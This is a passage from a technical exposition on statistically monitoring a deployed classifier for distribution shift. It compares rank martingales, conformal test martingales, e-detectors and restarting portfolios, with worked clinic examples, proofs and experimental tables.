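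The counting argument needs only exchangeability. Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2023) had already proved under that assumption, in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*, that the ranks behave like draws from a Pólya urn. The urn starts with one ball of each colour, and after each draw the ball goes back with another of the same colour. Each gap corresponds to a colour, so when a score falls in a gap, the next score is more likely to fall there too.

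With n = 3 there are four gaps. Suppose the first two new scores both exceed all three calibration scores.

| Gap | Probability for case 1 | Case 2, after one top rank | Case 3, after two top ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below all calibration scores | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Between the lower two | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Between the upper two | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Above all calibration scores | 1/4 | 2/5 | 3/6 |

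The probability that three new scores in a row land in the top gap is 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 = 1/20, because there are 20 equally probable ways to choose which three of the six scores are highest. Treating the ranks as independent would give (1/4)³ = 1/64, which makes the same data look much more surprising.

To bet, the clinic chooses its own probabilities q_j for the next rank before seeing it. Its wealth is then multiplied by q_j divided by the predicted probability of the gap j where the score falls. Under the null hypothesis, the mean of this factor is the sum of the q_j, which is 1, so the wealth is a test martingale, which Kuang and Xia call a **predictive rank martingale**. If the clinic always gives the top gap a probability of 1/2, the three top ranks multiply its wealth by 2, 1.25 and 1, for a product of 2.5. The naive calculation would give 2³ = 8.

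These shrinking factors resemble the effect of contamination. If every changed score exceeds every source score, as in the previous section's extreme example, the t-th changed case falls in the top gap, which has a predicted probability of t/(n + t). The best possible factor is therefore (n + t)/t. With a growing pool, the p-value is uniform between 0 and t/(n + t), which gives the same best possible factor, so the fixed sample has no advantage in this case.

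Any advantage of a fixed calibration sample over a growing pool must come from partial shifts, in which changed scores overlap with source scores, and from how the bets adapt. After a partial shift, changed scores keep falling into the same gaps between calibration scores with the same frequencies, and a bettor can learn these frequencies from past ranks. With a growing pool, the distribution of the p-value changes with every case.

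### The order and dispersion features

Choosing n + 1 probabilities before every case is hard. Kuang and Xia simplify the task with a feature h, a function chosen in advance that gives each rank a score. Let u_t = (R_t − 1)/n, which is the same quantity as p̂_t. The payoff is

Z_t = h(u_t) − (mean of h under the predicted probabilities),

and the case multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ_t·Z_t. The bet λ_t lies between −1 and 1, and the online Newton step learns it from earlier payoffs. The values of h span a range of at most 1, so the wealth can't become negative. Any feature gives a valid test, but different features detect different shifts.

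The order feature, h(u) = u − 1/2, detects a general rise or fall in the scores. In the example with n = 3, its values for the four gaps are −1/2, −1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. The predicted means for the three cases are 0, 0.1 and 0.17. Subtracting each from 1/2, the feature's value at the top rank, gives payoffs of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.33.

If the change comes at the first case, the average payoff of the t-th case is (n + 1)/(n + t) times that of the first. The average payoff in a growing pool shrinks at almost the same rate. The average payoff of a conditional conformal test martingale doesn't shrink, but the shift has to exceed the band. Suppose n = 1,000 and normally distributed scores rise by a quarter of a standard deviation. By the approximation in the previous section, the order feature needs about 110 changed cases to reach a wealth of 20 with the best bets. With a band of 0.043, the penalised bet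 needs about 670, because the penalty removes more than half of the average payoff.

The order feature misses shifts that raise as many scores as they lower. For example, a new camera might make the clinic's model more confident about some lesions and less confident about others, making both very low and very high entropies more common. An order bet's gains and losses would then cancel.

The dispersion feature, h(u) = |2u − 1| − 1/2, covers this case. It is positive at both ends of the calibration sample and negative in the middle. If normally distributed scores keep their mean but their standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.5, the order feature's mean stays at 0, while the dispersion feature's mean rises from 0 to about 0.126.

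A clinic that doesn't know which kind of shift to expect can bet half its starting capital on each feature and add up the resulting wealth. This is the mixture method described earlier, so the clinic's log wealth is at most ln 2 lower than if it had bet everything on the better feature.

### Marginal and calibration-conditional validity

The false-alarm bound for a predictive rank martingale is **marginal**, which means that it averages over all the calibration samples that the clinic might have drawn. The bound for a conditional conformal test martingale is **calibration-conditional**. With probability at least 1 − δ, the clinic draws a good calibration sample, and given that sample, the false-alarm probability is at most α. With a bad sample, it may be as high as 1. The overall false-alarm probability is therefore at most

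α(1 − δ) + δ = α + (1 − α)δ.

Shaer and colleagues used α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1 in their simulations with normal data, which gives an overall bound of 14.5 percent. An operator who wants 5 percent overall must choose δ below 0.05 and raise the threshold. With δ = 0.025, for example, the threshold rises from 20 to 39, and the band for n = 1,000 widens to 0.047.

But even when a marginal guarantee holds, the false-alarm probability can differ greatly between calibration samples. Suppose a clinic with three calibration scores bets all its capital every time on the top gap, the range above the highest calibration score. Its wealth reaches 20 if the first three new scores all land there (4 × 2.5 × 2 = 20), and otherwise it falls to zero. Averaged over calibration samples, the false-alarm probability is the intended 1/20. But if the highest of the three calibration scores lies at the median of the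 source distribution, the probability is 1/8, and if it lies at the 90th percentile, it is 1/1,000. A clinic that uses one sample for years would like a bound for that particular sample, which marginal validity doesn't provide.

Kuang and Xia show that the overall error of a conditional conformal test martingale can exceed α. In their extreme example for continuous scores, with five calibration scores, α = 0.01 and δ = 0.9, the false-alarm probability is at least 1.22 percent. They found no such problem in ordinary conditions. When they simulated 10,000 streams of 20,000 normal scores without a shift, using calibration samples of 10 to 5,000 scores, neither kind of martingale had a false-alarm rate above 5 percent.

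Tied scores are a more practical concern, because the argument for the penalty requires continuous scores. When Kuang and Xia ran Shaer and colleagues' released code on fair coin flips with 1,000 calibration flips, the code raised a false alarm in all 5,000 runs. The order feature, with ties broken at random, raised one in 3.4 percent of runs. The clinic would have the same problem if it used its flags as scores. If 20 percent of the calibration sample is flagged, p̂_t is 0.8 for a pass and 1 for a flag, so its mean is 0.84 when nothing has changed, far outside any reasonable band around 0.5.

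### Limits on power from a finite calibration sample

Kuang and Xia prove that a monitor is useless if its false-alarm probability is at most α given *every* calibration sample, for every possible source distribution. Such a monitor raises an alarm with probability at most α, whatever distribution the stream follows.

The proof starts with any calibration sample and any new distribution Q. The sample could have come from a source distribution that is almost identical to Q but gives a tiny probability to those calibration values. If the stream also comes from that source, there has been no shift, so the probability of an alarm given this sample must be at most α. As the tiny probability shrinks to zero, the source distribution approaches Q, and the bound also holds for a stream from Q. Conditional conformal test martingales avoid this result because their guarantee can fail for a fraction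 δ of calibration samples.

Marginal validity allows real power, but Kuang and Xia's second result limits it. Consider two situations:

- The calibration sample comes from P and the whole stream from Q, so the monitor should raise an alarm.
- Both come from Q, so an alarm is false and has probability at most α.

The stream has the same distribution in both situations, so only the n calibration scores can distinguish them. An endless stream would reveal Q completely but provide no further information about P. The power is therefore no greater than that of the best level-α test of whether n observations come from Q or from P.

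For normal scores whose mean shifts by μ standard deviations, this gives

power ≤ Φ(√n·|μ| − z),

where Φ is the normal distribution function and z is about 1.645 for α = 0.05. With 20 calibration scores and a shift of half a standard deviation, √20 × 0.5 − 1.645 ≈ 0.59, and Φ(0.59) ≈ 0.72. More than a quarter of such shifts will go undetected, however long the monitor runs.

| Calibration scores | Shift of 0.25 | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 |
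|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 72% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 55% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These ceilings apply to every monitor that is valid for all source distributions, including one with a growing pool. If the change comes later, the deployment cases before it also provide information about P, so the same argument applies with their number added to n. The ceilings don't apply when the source distribution is known exactly, as the clinic's flag rate was assumed to be in earlier sections.

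Shaer and colleagues' guarantee of eventual detection is consistent with this limit because it covers only calibration samples for which the shift exceeds the band. When n is small, many samples don't meet that condition.

### How the methods compare in experiments

Kuang and Xia, who developed the newer method, also ran the only comparison of the two. They repeated nine of Shaer and colleagues' settings with normal data, using 1,000 calibration scores, α = 0.05 and 1,000 runs per setting. For six of the nine settings, the table shows how many cases after the change it took for 80 percent of runs to raise an alarm. For the gradual rise, the count starts at the first case.

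| Change in the mean, in standard deviations | Order feature | Average of order and dispersion | Conditional conformal | Growing pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of 1 from the first case | 24 | 27 | 30 | 37 |
| Rise of 1.5 from the first case | 15 | 17 | 17 | 24 |
| Rise of 2 from the first case | 11 | 12 | 13 | 19 |
| Rise of 2 after about 200 cases | 27 | 27 | 34 | 38 |
| Rise of 2 after about 4,000 cases | 113 | 111 | 147 | 167 |
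| Gradual rise of 0.03 per case | 44 | 46 | 49 | 52 |

Across all nine settings, the order feature needed 10 to 23 percent fewer cases than the conditional conformal test martingale and 11 to 42 percent fewer than the growing pool.

Contamination can't explain much of the gap in the first three rows, because changed cases made up less than 4 percent of the growing pool when 80 percent of runs had raised an alarm. The size of the bets is a likelier explanation. As Kuang and Xia describe the procedures, a single case could raise the wealth by at most 25 percent with the growing pool, about 43 percent with the conditional conformal test martingale and about 50 percent with the order feature. For a rise of two standard deviations, the three procedures would need about 16, 10 and 9 cases respectively to reach a wealth of 20 if they always made the largest permitted bet. The observed times of 19,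 13 and 11 are in the same order and have similar gaps. A growing pool with larger bets would probably have done better. Kuang and Xia took the growing pool's rule for updating bets from Shaer and colleagues' code, so the same limit may also have favored the conditional method in Shaer and colleagues' own experiments.

The second experiment used shifts that leave the mean of the order feature unchanged. The calibration scores were again 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution. The new scores came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.5, or from a Laplace or t distribution with the same mean and variance as the calibration scores. After 1,000 cases, the order feature, the conditional conformal test martingale and the growing pool had detected almost none of these shifts, while the dispersion feature and the average had detected nearly all of them. This is strong evidence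 for using more than one feature, but not for using a fixed calibration sample, since a test with a growing pool could also bet on |2p − 1| instead of p.

The third experiment used CIFAR-10-C, a collection of small photographs with the same kinds of corruption as ImageNet-C. The score was again the entropy of a classifier's prediction. Kuang and Xia used very small calibration samples of clean images, followed by a stream of 5,000 images with one of 15 corruptions at the highest severity. Ten random splits for each corruption gave 150 runs per sample size. The table gives the number of images by which 80 percent of runs had raised an alarm.

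| Calibration images | Order feature | Average of order and dispersion | Growing pool | Conditional conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 40 | 176 | not within 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 28 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 26 | 40 | 94 |

Contamination probably matters here, because a growing pool that starts with 20 clean images is half contaminated after 20 changed ones. The conditional conformal test martingale is limited instead by its band, which at δ = 0.05 extends 0.30 on each side for 20 images and 0.19 for 50. It can detect only corruptions that move the mean of p̂_t by more than that.

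These sample sizes are far below the 500 that Shaer and colleagues recommend. The calibration images need no labels, so a clinic with an archive of source photographs could usually supply 500. The predictive rank martingale's large advantage on CIFAR-10-C therefore matters most for a new clinic or a rare type of patient, for which few source cases exist.

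## Changes that come late: detection delay and two kinds of false-alarm control

Most models work normally for a while before anything changes, and a monitor that bets throughout this period loses wealth. In the flag-rate example, the bet b = 1 loses about 0.061 in log wealth per case while the flag rate stays at 20 percent, or about 244 units over 4,000 unchanged cases. If the flag rate then jumps to 40 percent, log wealth grows by 0.101 per case, so the clinic needs about 2,400 changed cases to recover its starting capital and another 30 to reach the threshold of 20. The bet b = 1.25 gives the fastest growth after the change, but it loses 366 units beforehand and needs about 3,500 changed cases to recover them.

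Adaptive bets lose much less because they stay close to zero while nothing changes, but they face a similar problem. For example, Kuang and Xia's guarantee for the online Newton step is only relative to the best constant bet over the whole stream. After 4,000 unchanged cases, even that bet needs about 325 changed cases to bring the wealth to 20.

The online Newton step also adjusts the bet more slowly as the sum in its denominator grows. After 4,000 unchanged cases, the sum is about 640, and the bet at first rises by only about 0.0007 per changed case, towards a limit of 0.5.

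One solution is to reset the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1, as CUSUM does. Each reset adds capital, so Ville's inequality no longer applies, and the monitor needs a different kind of false-alarm guarantee.

### Two ways to limit false alarms

The anytime-valid monitors in the earlier sections bound the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm. Classical methods such as CUSUM instead bound the **average run length**, the mean time to a false alarm. If τ is the time of the alarm, the two requirements are

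P(τ < ∞) ≤ α and E[τ] ≥ A.

The first requirement is stricter, because a monitor whose probability of never raising a false alarm is at least 1 − α has an infinite average run length. A monitor that meets only the second requirement may be certain to raise a false alarm eventually. Huang and Veeravalli (2025) point this out for CUSUM with a fixed threshold in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*.

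A long average run length also allows many early alarms. The monitor for heart attack patients in *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) has an average run length of about 180 measurements. Since the run length is roughly exponential, the chance of a false alarm within the first 60 measurements is 28 percent. Among patients who survived, 39 percent had an alarm in that time, which suggests that their potassium levels were not constant either.

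A monitor that raised a false alarm at the first case with probability 1/2, and otherwise never raised one, would have an infinite average run length. *Discussion on "Is Average Run Length to False Alarm Always an Informative Criterion?"* (2008) proposes local limits on the probability of a false detection instead.

### E-detectors

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, build monitors with a guaranteed average run length from e-processes. An **e-detector** is a nonnegative process M that satisfies

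E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

at every stopping time τ when nothing has changed. An e-process would have 1 on the right-hand side, so an e-detector's expected value may grow as the monitor runs. If the monitor raises an alarm when M first reaches A, then M_τ is at least A, and therefore A ≤ E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]. If there is a chance that the alarm never comes, E[τ] is infinite and the guarantee holds anyway.

The clinic builds an e-detector by starting a new game with one unit of capital at every case and keeping all the earlier games running. The sum of the games' wealths is an e-detector because each game's expected wealth is at most 1 and the clinic has started τ games by time τ. The clinic can also use the largest wealth among the games, which is never more than the sum.

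If every game uses the same factor L_n for case n, the clinic doesn't need to track the games separately. The updates are

sum: M_n = L_n·(M_{n−1} + 1)

maximum: M_n = L_n·max(M_{n−1}, 1),

both starting from M₀ = 0. With likelihood ratios as factors, the sum is a classical statistic called Shiryaev–Roberts, and the maximum is CUSUM. With the same threshold, the sum always raises an alarm at least as early as the maximum. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the sum unless the operator knows enough about the unchanged data to calculate a lower threshold for the maximum.

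Suppose the clinic bets b = 1.25 in every game and sets A = 1,000. A game that starts with the first changed case needs about ln 1,000/0.105 ≈ 66 cases to reach the threshold on its own, whether the change comes after 10 cases or after 4,000. Older games can only make the alarm come sooner. But the average run length is between 1,000 and about 2,000 cases, so by the exponential approximation, the chance of at least one false alarm in 4,000 unchanged cases is between 86 and 98 percent.

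Shin and colleagues tested their e-detector on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's point margins from 2010 to 2018. They treated an average margin of −1 or worse as the unchanged state and assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points. The e-detector, set to an average run length of at least 1,000 games (more than ten regular seasons), raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

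E-detectors also bound the probability of a false alarm in a limited period, as Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, note:

P(τ ≤ m) ≤ m/A.

If no shift occurs, the probability of a false alarm within the first m cases is at most m/A. This bound follows from applying the definition at the earlier of τ and m. The monitor's expected value at that time is at most m, and its actual value is at least A if it has raised an alarm. A clinic that plans to replace its model after 10,000 cases could set A = 200,000 and have at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm before then.

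### Dividing one unit of capital among all start times

The sum of the games fails to be an e-process only because the clinic puts in new capital at every case. The clinic can instead divide a single unit of capital among all possible start times in advance, giving a share π_s to the game that starts at case s. Each share stays in cash until its game starts. Because the shares add up to 1, the total wealth is another mixture and therefore an e-process. Raising an alarm when it reaches 1/α keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm to at most α.

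However, a game with a small share π_s needs an extra ln(1/π_s) in log wealth to reach the alarm threshold, so the shares must shrink slowly. If the clinic gave half its capital to the first game, a quarter to the second and so on, detecting a change after 4,000 cases would require about 2,770 extra units of log wealth, far more than a single bet loses by waiting.

Liu and colleagues use the shares

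π_s = ln 2·(1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2)).

The weights add up to 1, because all the terms except the first cancel, and they shrink only slightly faster than 1/s. After 4,000 cases, 8 percent of the capital is still reserved for games that haven't started. For a change after t₀ cases, dividing the capital this way lowers log-wealth by about ln t₀ + 2 ln ln t₀, plus a small constant. For t₀ = 4,000, the leading term is 8.3 units, and recovering it takes about 80 changed cases at a growth rate of 0.105. Recovering the full 12.9 units takes about 123 cases. Reaching a wealth of 20 requires another 3.0 units, so the total delay is about 150 cases, compared with more than 2,400 for the single bet b = 1.

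Liu and colleagues apply these shares to the penalised bet of conditional conformal test martingales, where the best bet is unknown. They first rewrite each bet as a split of the wealth among cash, an up asset and a down asset. Cash keeps its value, while the up and down assets earn the returns of the largest permitted bets on a rise and a fall in the scores. A bet of 0.3 on a rise, for example, keeps 70 percent of the wealth in cash and puts 30 percent in the up asset.

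The clinic can then use Thomas Cover's universal portfolio, a version of the mixture method. It spreads its capital over every fixed division among the three assets and lets each part grow. After m cases, its log wealth is at most ln(2m + 1) below that of the best fixed division, whatever the scores were. The **restarting universal portfolio** starts a new copy of the portfolio at every case, with the shares π_s. A copy that starts at the change has lost nothing during the unchanged period and learns only from changed cases.

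A portfolio that holds both the up and the down asset incurs the penalty on both, even though the two bets partly cancel. Liu and colleagues therefore use the portfolio only to choose the net bet, and calculate the evidence as if the monitor had placed that bet directly. This never gives less wealth than the portfolio would. The operator chooses only α and the band's failure probability δ. The false-alarm guarantee is the same as for Shaer and colleagues' method.

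Their theorem shows how the expected detection delay grows with t₀, but its bound is too loose to predict the length of the delay. For a rise of one standard deviation after 4,000 cases, with 1,000 calibration scores, the bound is roughly 15,700 cases if the calibration sample is typical, while the mean delay in their simulations was 56 cases.

### Why the delay must grow

A cleverer monitor couldn't avoid this logarithmic growth. Liu and colleagues prove that if the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, the delay must grow at least like ln t₀ for some change times, even if the monitor knows both distributions exactly. The proof has four steps:

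1. Divide the period from case t to case 2t into windows of d cases each. There are about t/d of them.
2. When nothing changes, the first alarm can fall in only one window. The false-alarm probabilities of the windows therefore add up to at most α, and at least one window has a probability of at most about αd/t.
3. Suppose the change comes at the start of that window. If the monitor is to detect it within d cases with probability q, the change must raise the probability of an alarm in the window from αd/t to q.
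4. Only the d cases in the window can cause this increase. Their distributions before and after the change differ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of d·K, where K is the divergence for one case. Raising the probability that far requires d·K ≥ q·ln(t/(αd)) − ln 2.

So d must be at least of order ln(t/α)/K. The total probability of a false alarm over an endless stream can be at most α, so most windows can have only a very small share of it.

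Huang and Veeravalli reach a similar conclusion for monitors that run for a fixed number of cases T. They measure the delay that a monitor has at most a chosen probability of exceeding, and prove that it grows at least as fast as ln T. For the clinic's jump from 20 to 40 percent, with T = 4,000 and both error probabilities at 5 percent, the leading terms of their bound give a delay of about 50 cases. Their method, which doesn't require the operator to know T, keeps CUSUM's unweighted start times but raises the alarm threshold over time. In one version, the threshold for the log statistic rises from 3.5 at the first case to 20.1 at the 4,000th.

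The problem is worse if the clinic has no calibration sample and doesn't know the source distribution. Saha and Ramdas consider monitors that must treat a stream as unchanged if it follows *any* single distribution in a large class. If the stream had followed the new distribution from the first case, such a monitor would have to raise no alarm with probability at least 1 − α. After a change from another distribution in the class, there is therefore a positive probability that it never raises an alarm, provided that any data possible under one distribution is also possible under the other. The expected delay is then infinite, so Saha and Ramdas instead give a bound on the delay that holds with high probability.

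### Experiments with late changes

Liu and colleagues compared their portfolio with a conditional conformal test martingale and with an ordinary one that uses a growing pool. Both martingales learn their bets with the online Newton step. The simulations used normal scores and 100 runs per setting. The ImageNet-C experiment placed up to 8,000 clean photographs before the corrupted ones and used 15 corruptions with ten random splits each. The table shows median delays, with α = 0.05 throughout.

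| Shift | Calibration scores | Unchanged cases | Restarting portfolio | Conditional conformal | Growing pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rises by 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 22 | 24 | 31 |
| Mean rises by 1 | 1,000 | 600 | 48 | 73 | 84 |
| Mean rises by 1 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 54 | 216 | 227 |
| Mean rises by 0.015 per case | 2,000 | 0 | 65 | 64 | 67 |
| Mean rises by 0.015 per case | 2,000 | 4,000 | 88 | 179 | 197 |
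| Corrupted photographs | 1,000 | 0 | 17 | 67 | 75 |
| Corrupted photographs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 42 | 84.5 | 78 |
| Corrupted photographs | 1,000 | 8,000 | 50.5 | 244.5 | 264 |
| Corrupted photographs | 100 | 1,000 | 90.5 | 130.5 | 80.5 |
| Corrupted photographs | 100 | 8,000 | 114.5 | 388 | 250.5 |

The portfolio's delay levels off as the unchanged period grows, while the delays of the other two monitors keep rising roughly in proportion to it. In the simulations, the median log wealth of all three monitors was still between −1 and 0 when the change came, so the martingales had lost little wealth. They were slow because their bets took a long time to move away from zero.

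The large gap for photographs corrupted from the start comes mostly from the martingales' warm-up of about 50 photographs. Without the warm-up, the detection delays of the portfolio and the conditional martingale are within two cases of each other. When 125 clean photographs come first, the warm-up ends before the corruption starts. With 1,000 calibration photographs, the conditional martingale then detects the change slightly faster than the portfolio, after 28 cases rather than 33.

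Restarting solves the problem of late changes but can't make up for a small calibration sample. With only 100 calibration photographs, the growing pool detects a change sooner than the portfolio until between 1,000 and 2,000 clean photographs have come before it, because the pool adds these to its comparison data while the portfolio's band doesn't narrow. For the "digital" group of corruptions, which were the hardest to detect, the portfolio's median delay after 8,000 clean photographs was about 1,065 cases, compared with 384 for the growing pool.

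On 300 streams of 8,500 to 12,400 clean photographs, the portfolio raised one false alarm and the conditional martingale raised none. Neither competing method restarts, so the experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from the universal portfolio and how much would come from restarting any reasonable bet.

The universal portfolio is slow to compute because each copy learns from its own starting point. A direct calculation for T cases takes time proportional to T³. Liu and colleagues reduce this to T² ln T by processing many start times together. On one processor core, 12,000 cases took 43 seconds instead of 242, but needed 7.8 gigabytes of memory instead of 0.8. They estimate that a machine with 32 gigabytes could handle about 20,000 cases.

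A clinic that is content with a few fixed bets can avoid this cost. For each bet, the total wealth S_n of the games that have started follows

S_n = L_n·(S_{n−1} + π_n),

so each new case takes one addition and one multiplication. The clinic can then average the results over its bets, and the false-alarm bound still holds.

### Choosing a guarantee

The table compares the options for the clinic, using b = 1.25 in every game and a jump in the flag rate from 20 to 40 percent. Each delay is the required log wealth divided by the growth rate, so the delays leave out random variation and any contribution from games that started earlier.

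| Monitor | False-alarm guarantee | Delay if the first case is changed | Delay after 4,000 unchanged cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One game from the start | At most 5% ever | 29 | 3,500 |
| Shares π_s for all start times | At most 5% ever | 38 | 150 |
| E-detector, A = 200,000 | At most 5% within 10,000 cases | 117 | 117 |
| E-detector, A = 1,000 | Average run length of at least 1,000 | 66 | 66 |

Cobb and Van Looveren argue that operators need to specify how often they will accept a false alarm. The right guarantee also depends on how they respond to one. If an alarm leads the clinic to withdraw or retrain its model, a bound on the probability of any false alarm is worth the longer delay. If it only prompts a technician to check the camera, after which monitoring starts again, an average run length suits better, and the clinic can set A by how many unnecessary checks it will accept. For a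 model with a planned replacement date, the bound for a limited period is a sensible compromise.

None of these guarantees establishes when the change happened. A real alarm comes some time after the change, with a delay that depends on the size of the shift and on chance, while a false alarm occurs without any change. If the clinic re-examined only the lesions it saw after a real alarm, it would miss those the model assessed between the change and the alarm.

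The start time of the richest game is a natural estimate of when the change began, and it is the maximum-likelihood estimate if the bets are likelihood ratios that use the correct new flag rate. However, it gives no margin of error. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, construct a confidence set for the change time that works with any detector if the cases are independent and the source distribution is known. For each candidate time up to the alarm, they test whether the earlier cases look too much like changed data or the later ones too much like source data, and they keep the candidate if neither is true.

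The set contains the true change time with probability at least 1 − α, given that the alarm came after the change. Saha and Ramdas prove that this condition is necessary for detectors with a finite average run length. Such a detector may raise its alarm before the change, and then no set of times before the alarm can contain the true change time.

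## Detecting a rise in model error with no new labels

The monitors described so far don't separate harmful shifts from benign ones. With true labels, the clinic could test for a rise in error directly. The main label-free methods adapt that test by replacing the model's actual errors with predicted ones.

### The labelled test

Podkopaev and Ramdas compare two bounds. The clinic first uses labelled source cases to compute an upper confidence bound U on the source risk R_S(f), which fails with probability at most δ_S. It then follows the running risk in deployment,

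R̄_t = (1/t)·(expected loss on case 1 + … + expected loss on case t),

with lower bounds L₁, L₂, … from a confidence sequence that fails with probability at most δ_T. The monitor raises an alarm when

L_t > U + ε.

Suppose the running risk never exceeds R_S(f) + ε. If both bounds are correct, then L_t ≤ R̄_t ≤ R_S(f) + ε ≤ U + ε at every t, so there is no alarm. A false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to fail, which happens with probability at most δ_S + δ_T.

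This argument holds for any type of shift, even if every case comes from a different distribution, as long as the loss is bounded and the cases are independent. The betting bound described earlier applies only when all cases have the same expected loss. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use an empirical-Bernstein bound, which adapts to the variance of the losses and stays valid when their mean drifts. In one simulation, the share of one class rose from 25 to 85 percent, by 10 points every 200 cases, and the test with this bound consistently detected the harm.

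They also tested a digit classifier on artificially corrupted images, using a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only translation, which moves and distorts the digit slightly, was consistently harmful. It arguably looks like the mildest of the corruptions, so a person inspecting the images would probably have expected others to be more harmful.

The bound on the source risk can make the test much less sensitive than the tolerance alone would. If the clinic has 1,000 labelled source cases with an error rate of 10 percent, Hoeffding's inequality with δ_S = 0.025 gives U ≈ 14.3 percent, which is 4.3 points above the observed rate. With a tolerance of five points, L_t must exceed 19.3 percent, so the error rate has to nearly double before the clinic can expect an alarm. Bounds that use the variance of the losses are tighter. In a similar setting, Podkopaev and Ramdas had a margin of about 2.5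 points instead of 4.3.

### What the running average hides

Suppose f is wrong on 10 percent of the first 4,000 cases and on 30 percent of all later ones. The running risk passes 15 percent only after another 1,333 cases. Until then the null hypothesis is true, so a valid monitor raises an alarm with probability at most α, although f is wrong three times as often as before. With U at 14.3 percent, the running risk passes the alarm threshold only after about 3,500 changed cases, and the lower bound passes it later still. If the cause is a camera fault that somebody repairs after 500 cases, the running risk peaks at 12.2 percent and the monitor should never report it.

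Podkopaev and Ramdas mention starting a new test at every case as a remedy, much like an e-detector. This guarantees only that the average run length is at least 1/δ. With δ = 0.05, the guarantee is just 20 cases, so the clinic would need a far smaller δ.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, change the null hypothesis instead. They fix a limit c, such as 15 percent, and test whether

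E[Z_t | the past] ≤ c at every time t,

where Z_t is the loss on case t. This hypothesis is false as soon as a single case has an expected loss above c, and the cases need not be independent. The evidence is the wealth from the earlier betting game, which each case multiplies by 1 + b_t(Z_t − c), with b_t between 0 and 1/c.

The new hypothesis doesn't by itself make the alarm any faster. Since ln(1 + x) is never larger than x, a constant bet b has a log wealth of at most b times the sum of all the differences Z_t − c. The wealth therefore can't rise above 1 until the observed average loss exceeds c, which in the example again takes about 1,333 changed cases. Timans and colleagues give a rough worst-case delay for a constant bet. If the change comes after T cases and raises the risk to c + μ, their proof gives about

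(ln(1/δ) + b·c·T)/(b·μ),

where δ is the false-alarm probability. The worst case is a model that made no errors at all before the change, because every correct answer then cost the bettor money. For the clinic, with T = 4,000 and c = μ = 0.15, the delay is more than 4,000 cases.

The speed has to come from the bets. Timans and colleagues use

b_t = (m − c)/(v + (m − c)²),

where m and v are the mean and variance of past losses. They set the bet to zero when m is below c and cap it at 1/(2c). If m covers the whole stream, the monitor still waits for the running average to pass c, so they compute it over a sliding window, of 50 cases in some experiments. Once the window contains only changed cases, the clinic's bet is about 0.65 and the wealth grows twentyfold in about 50 cases. A short window also leads to losing bets whenever a few errors cluster by chance. By a rough calculation, these cost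 the clinic about 5 units of log wealth over the 4,000 unchanged cases, which takes another 80 or so changed cases to recover. The total delay is then around 150 cases. The false-alarm bound survives if the window affects only the bets, but not if the monitor also forgets its old losses and recomputes its wealth from the window alone.

In one of their experiments, a detector had to separate photographs of objects from photographs of house numbers. The share of house numbers rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. The betting test had the shortest detection delays of the methods with a false-alarm guarantee. The raw running average followed the true risk closely but raised too many false alarms. That result is little evidence about Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, which puts a confidence bound around the average.

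Timans and colleagues run one such test for each possible decision threshold of the model. The false-alarm guarantee covers each threshold separately, so a clinic that watches 50 thresholds should expect more false alarms than one that watches only one. Both this test and the running-risk test need the true label of each case they count, and the clinic doesn't have those labels.

### Replacing errors with predicted errors

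Without new labels, a second model, called an **error estimator**, can predict the errors of the original model, f. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) argue in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* that this can be easier than predicting the labels. If f does badly on a few subgroups, the error estimator only has to recognise those subgroups.

One could simply put the estimated errors into the labelled test. Amoukou and colleagues call this the plug-in approach and found it unreliable. An imprecise estimator often gets the size of the errors wrong, and nobody can check it in deployment. They expect it to be better at ranking cases, so their own method uses only whether an estimate is high or low:

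1. Train the error estimator r̂ on labelled source cases, with the input X as its input and f's error E as its target.
2. On other labelled source cases, choose a threshold q for true errors and a threshold q̂ for estimated errors. A case has a high error if E > q, and the monitor selects it if r̂(X) > q̂. Amoukou and colleagues search a grid of threshold pairs and keep those for which less than 20 percent of the selected cases are false discoveries, meaning that their true error is low. From these they take the pair that selects the largest share of the high-error cases.
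3. In deployment, compute the share of cases selected so far.
4. Subtract the share of all source cases that were false discoveries, and then subtract margins for statistical uncertainty. Raise an alarm if the result exceeds an upper bound on the source share of high-error cases plus the tolerance.

At the clinic an answer is either right or wrong, so a high error means a wrong answer. Suppose the monitor selects 8 percent of source cases, made up of 6.4 percentage points of wrong answers and 1.6 points of right ones. It misses the other 3.6 points of f's 10 percent error rate. If the selected share later rises to 21.6 percent, the monitor subtracts the 1.6 points for right answers and reports that f is now wrong on at least 20 percent of cases.

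To derive this bound, average all probabilities over the first t deployment cases:

1. The share of high-error cases is the share that are selected and have a high error, plus the share that are not selected and have a high error.
2. Dropping the second part leaves a lower bound, the share that are selected and have a high error.
3. That equals the selected share minus the share that are selected and have a low error. The monitor can observe the first term but not the second.
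4. Replace the second term with its value on the source distribution, which the clinic can estimate from labelled data.

Step 4 preserves the lower bound only if the term has not grown. This is **Assumption 4.1** of Amoukou and colleagues: at every time t,

(1/t)·Σ P_k(r̂(X) > q̂, E ≤ q) ≤ P_S(r̂(X) > q̂, E ≤ q),

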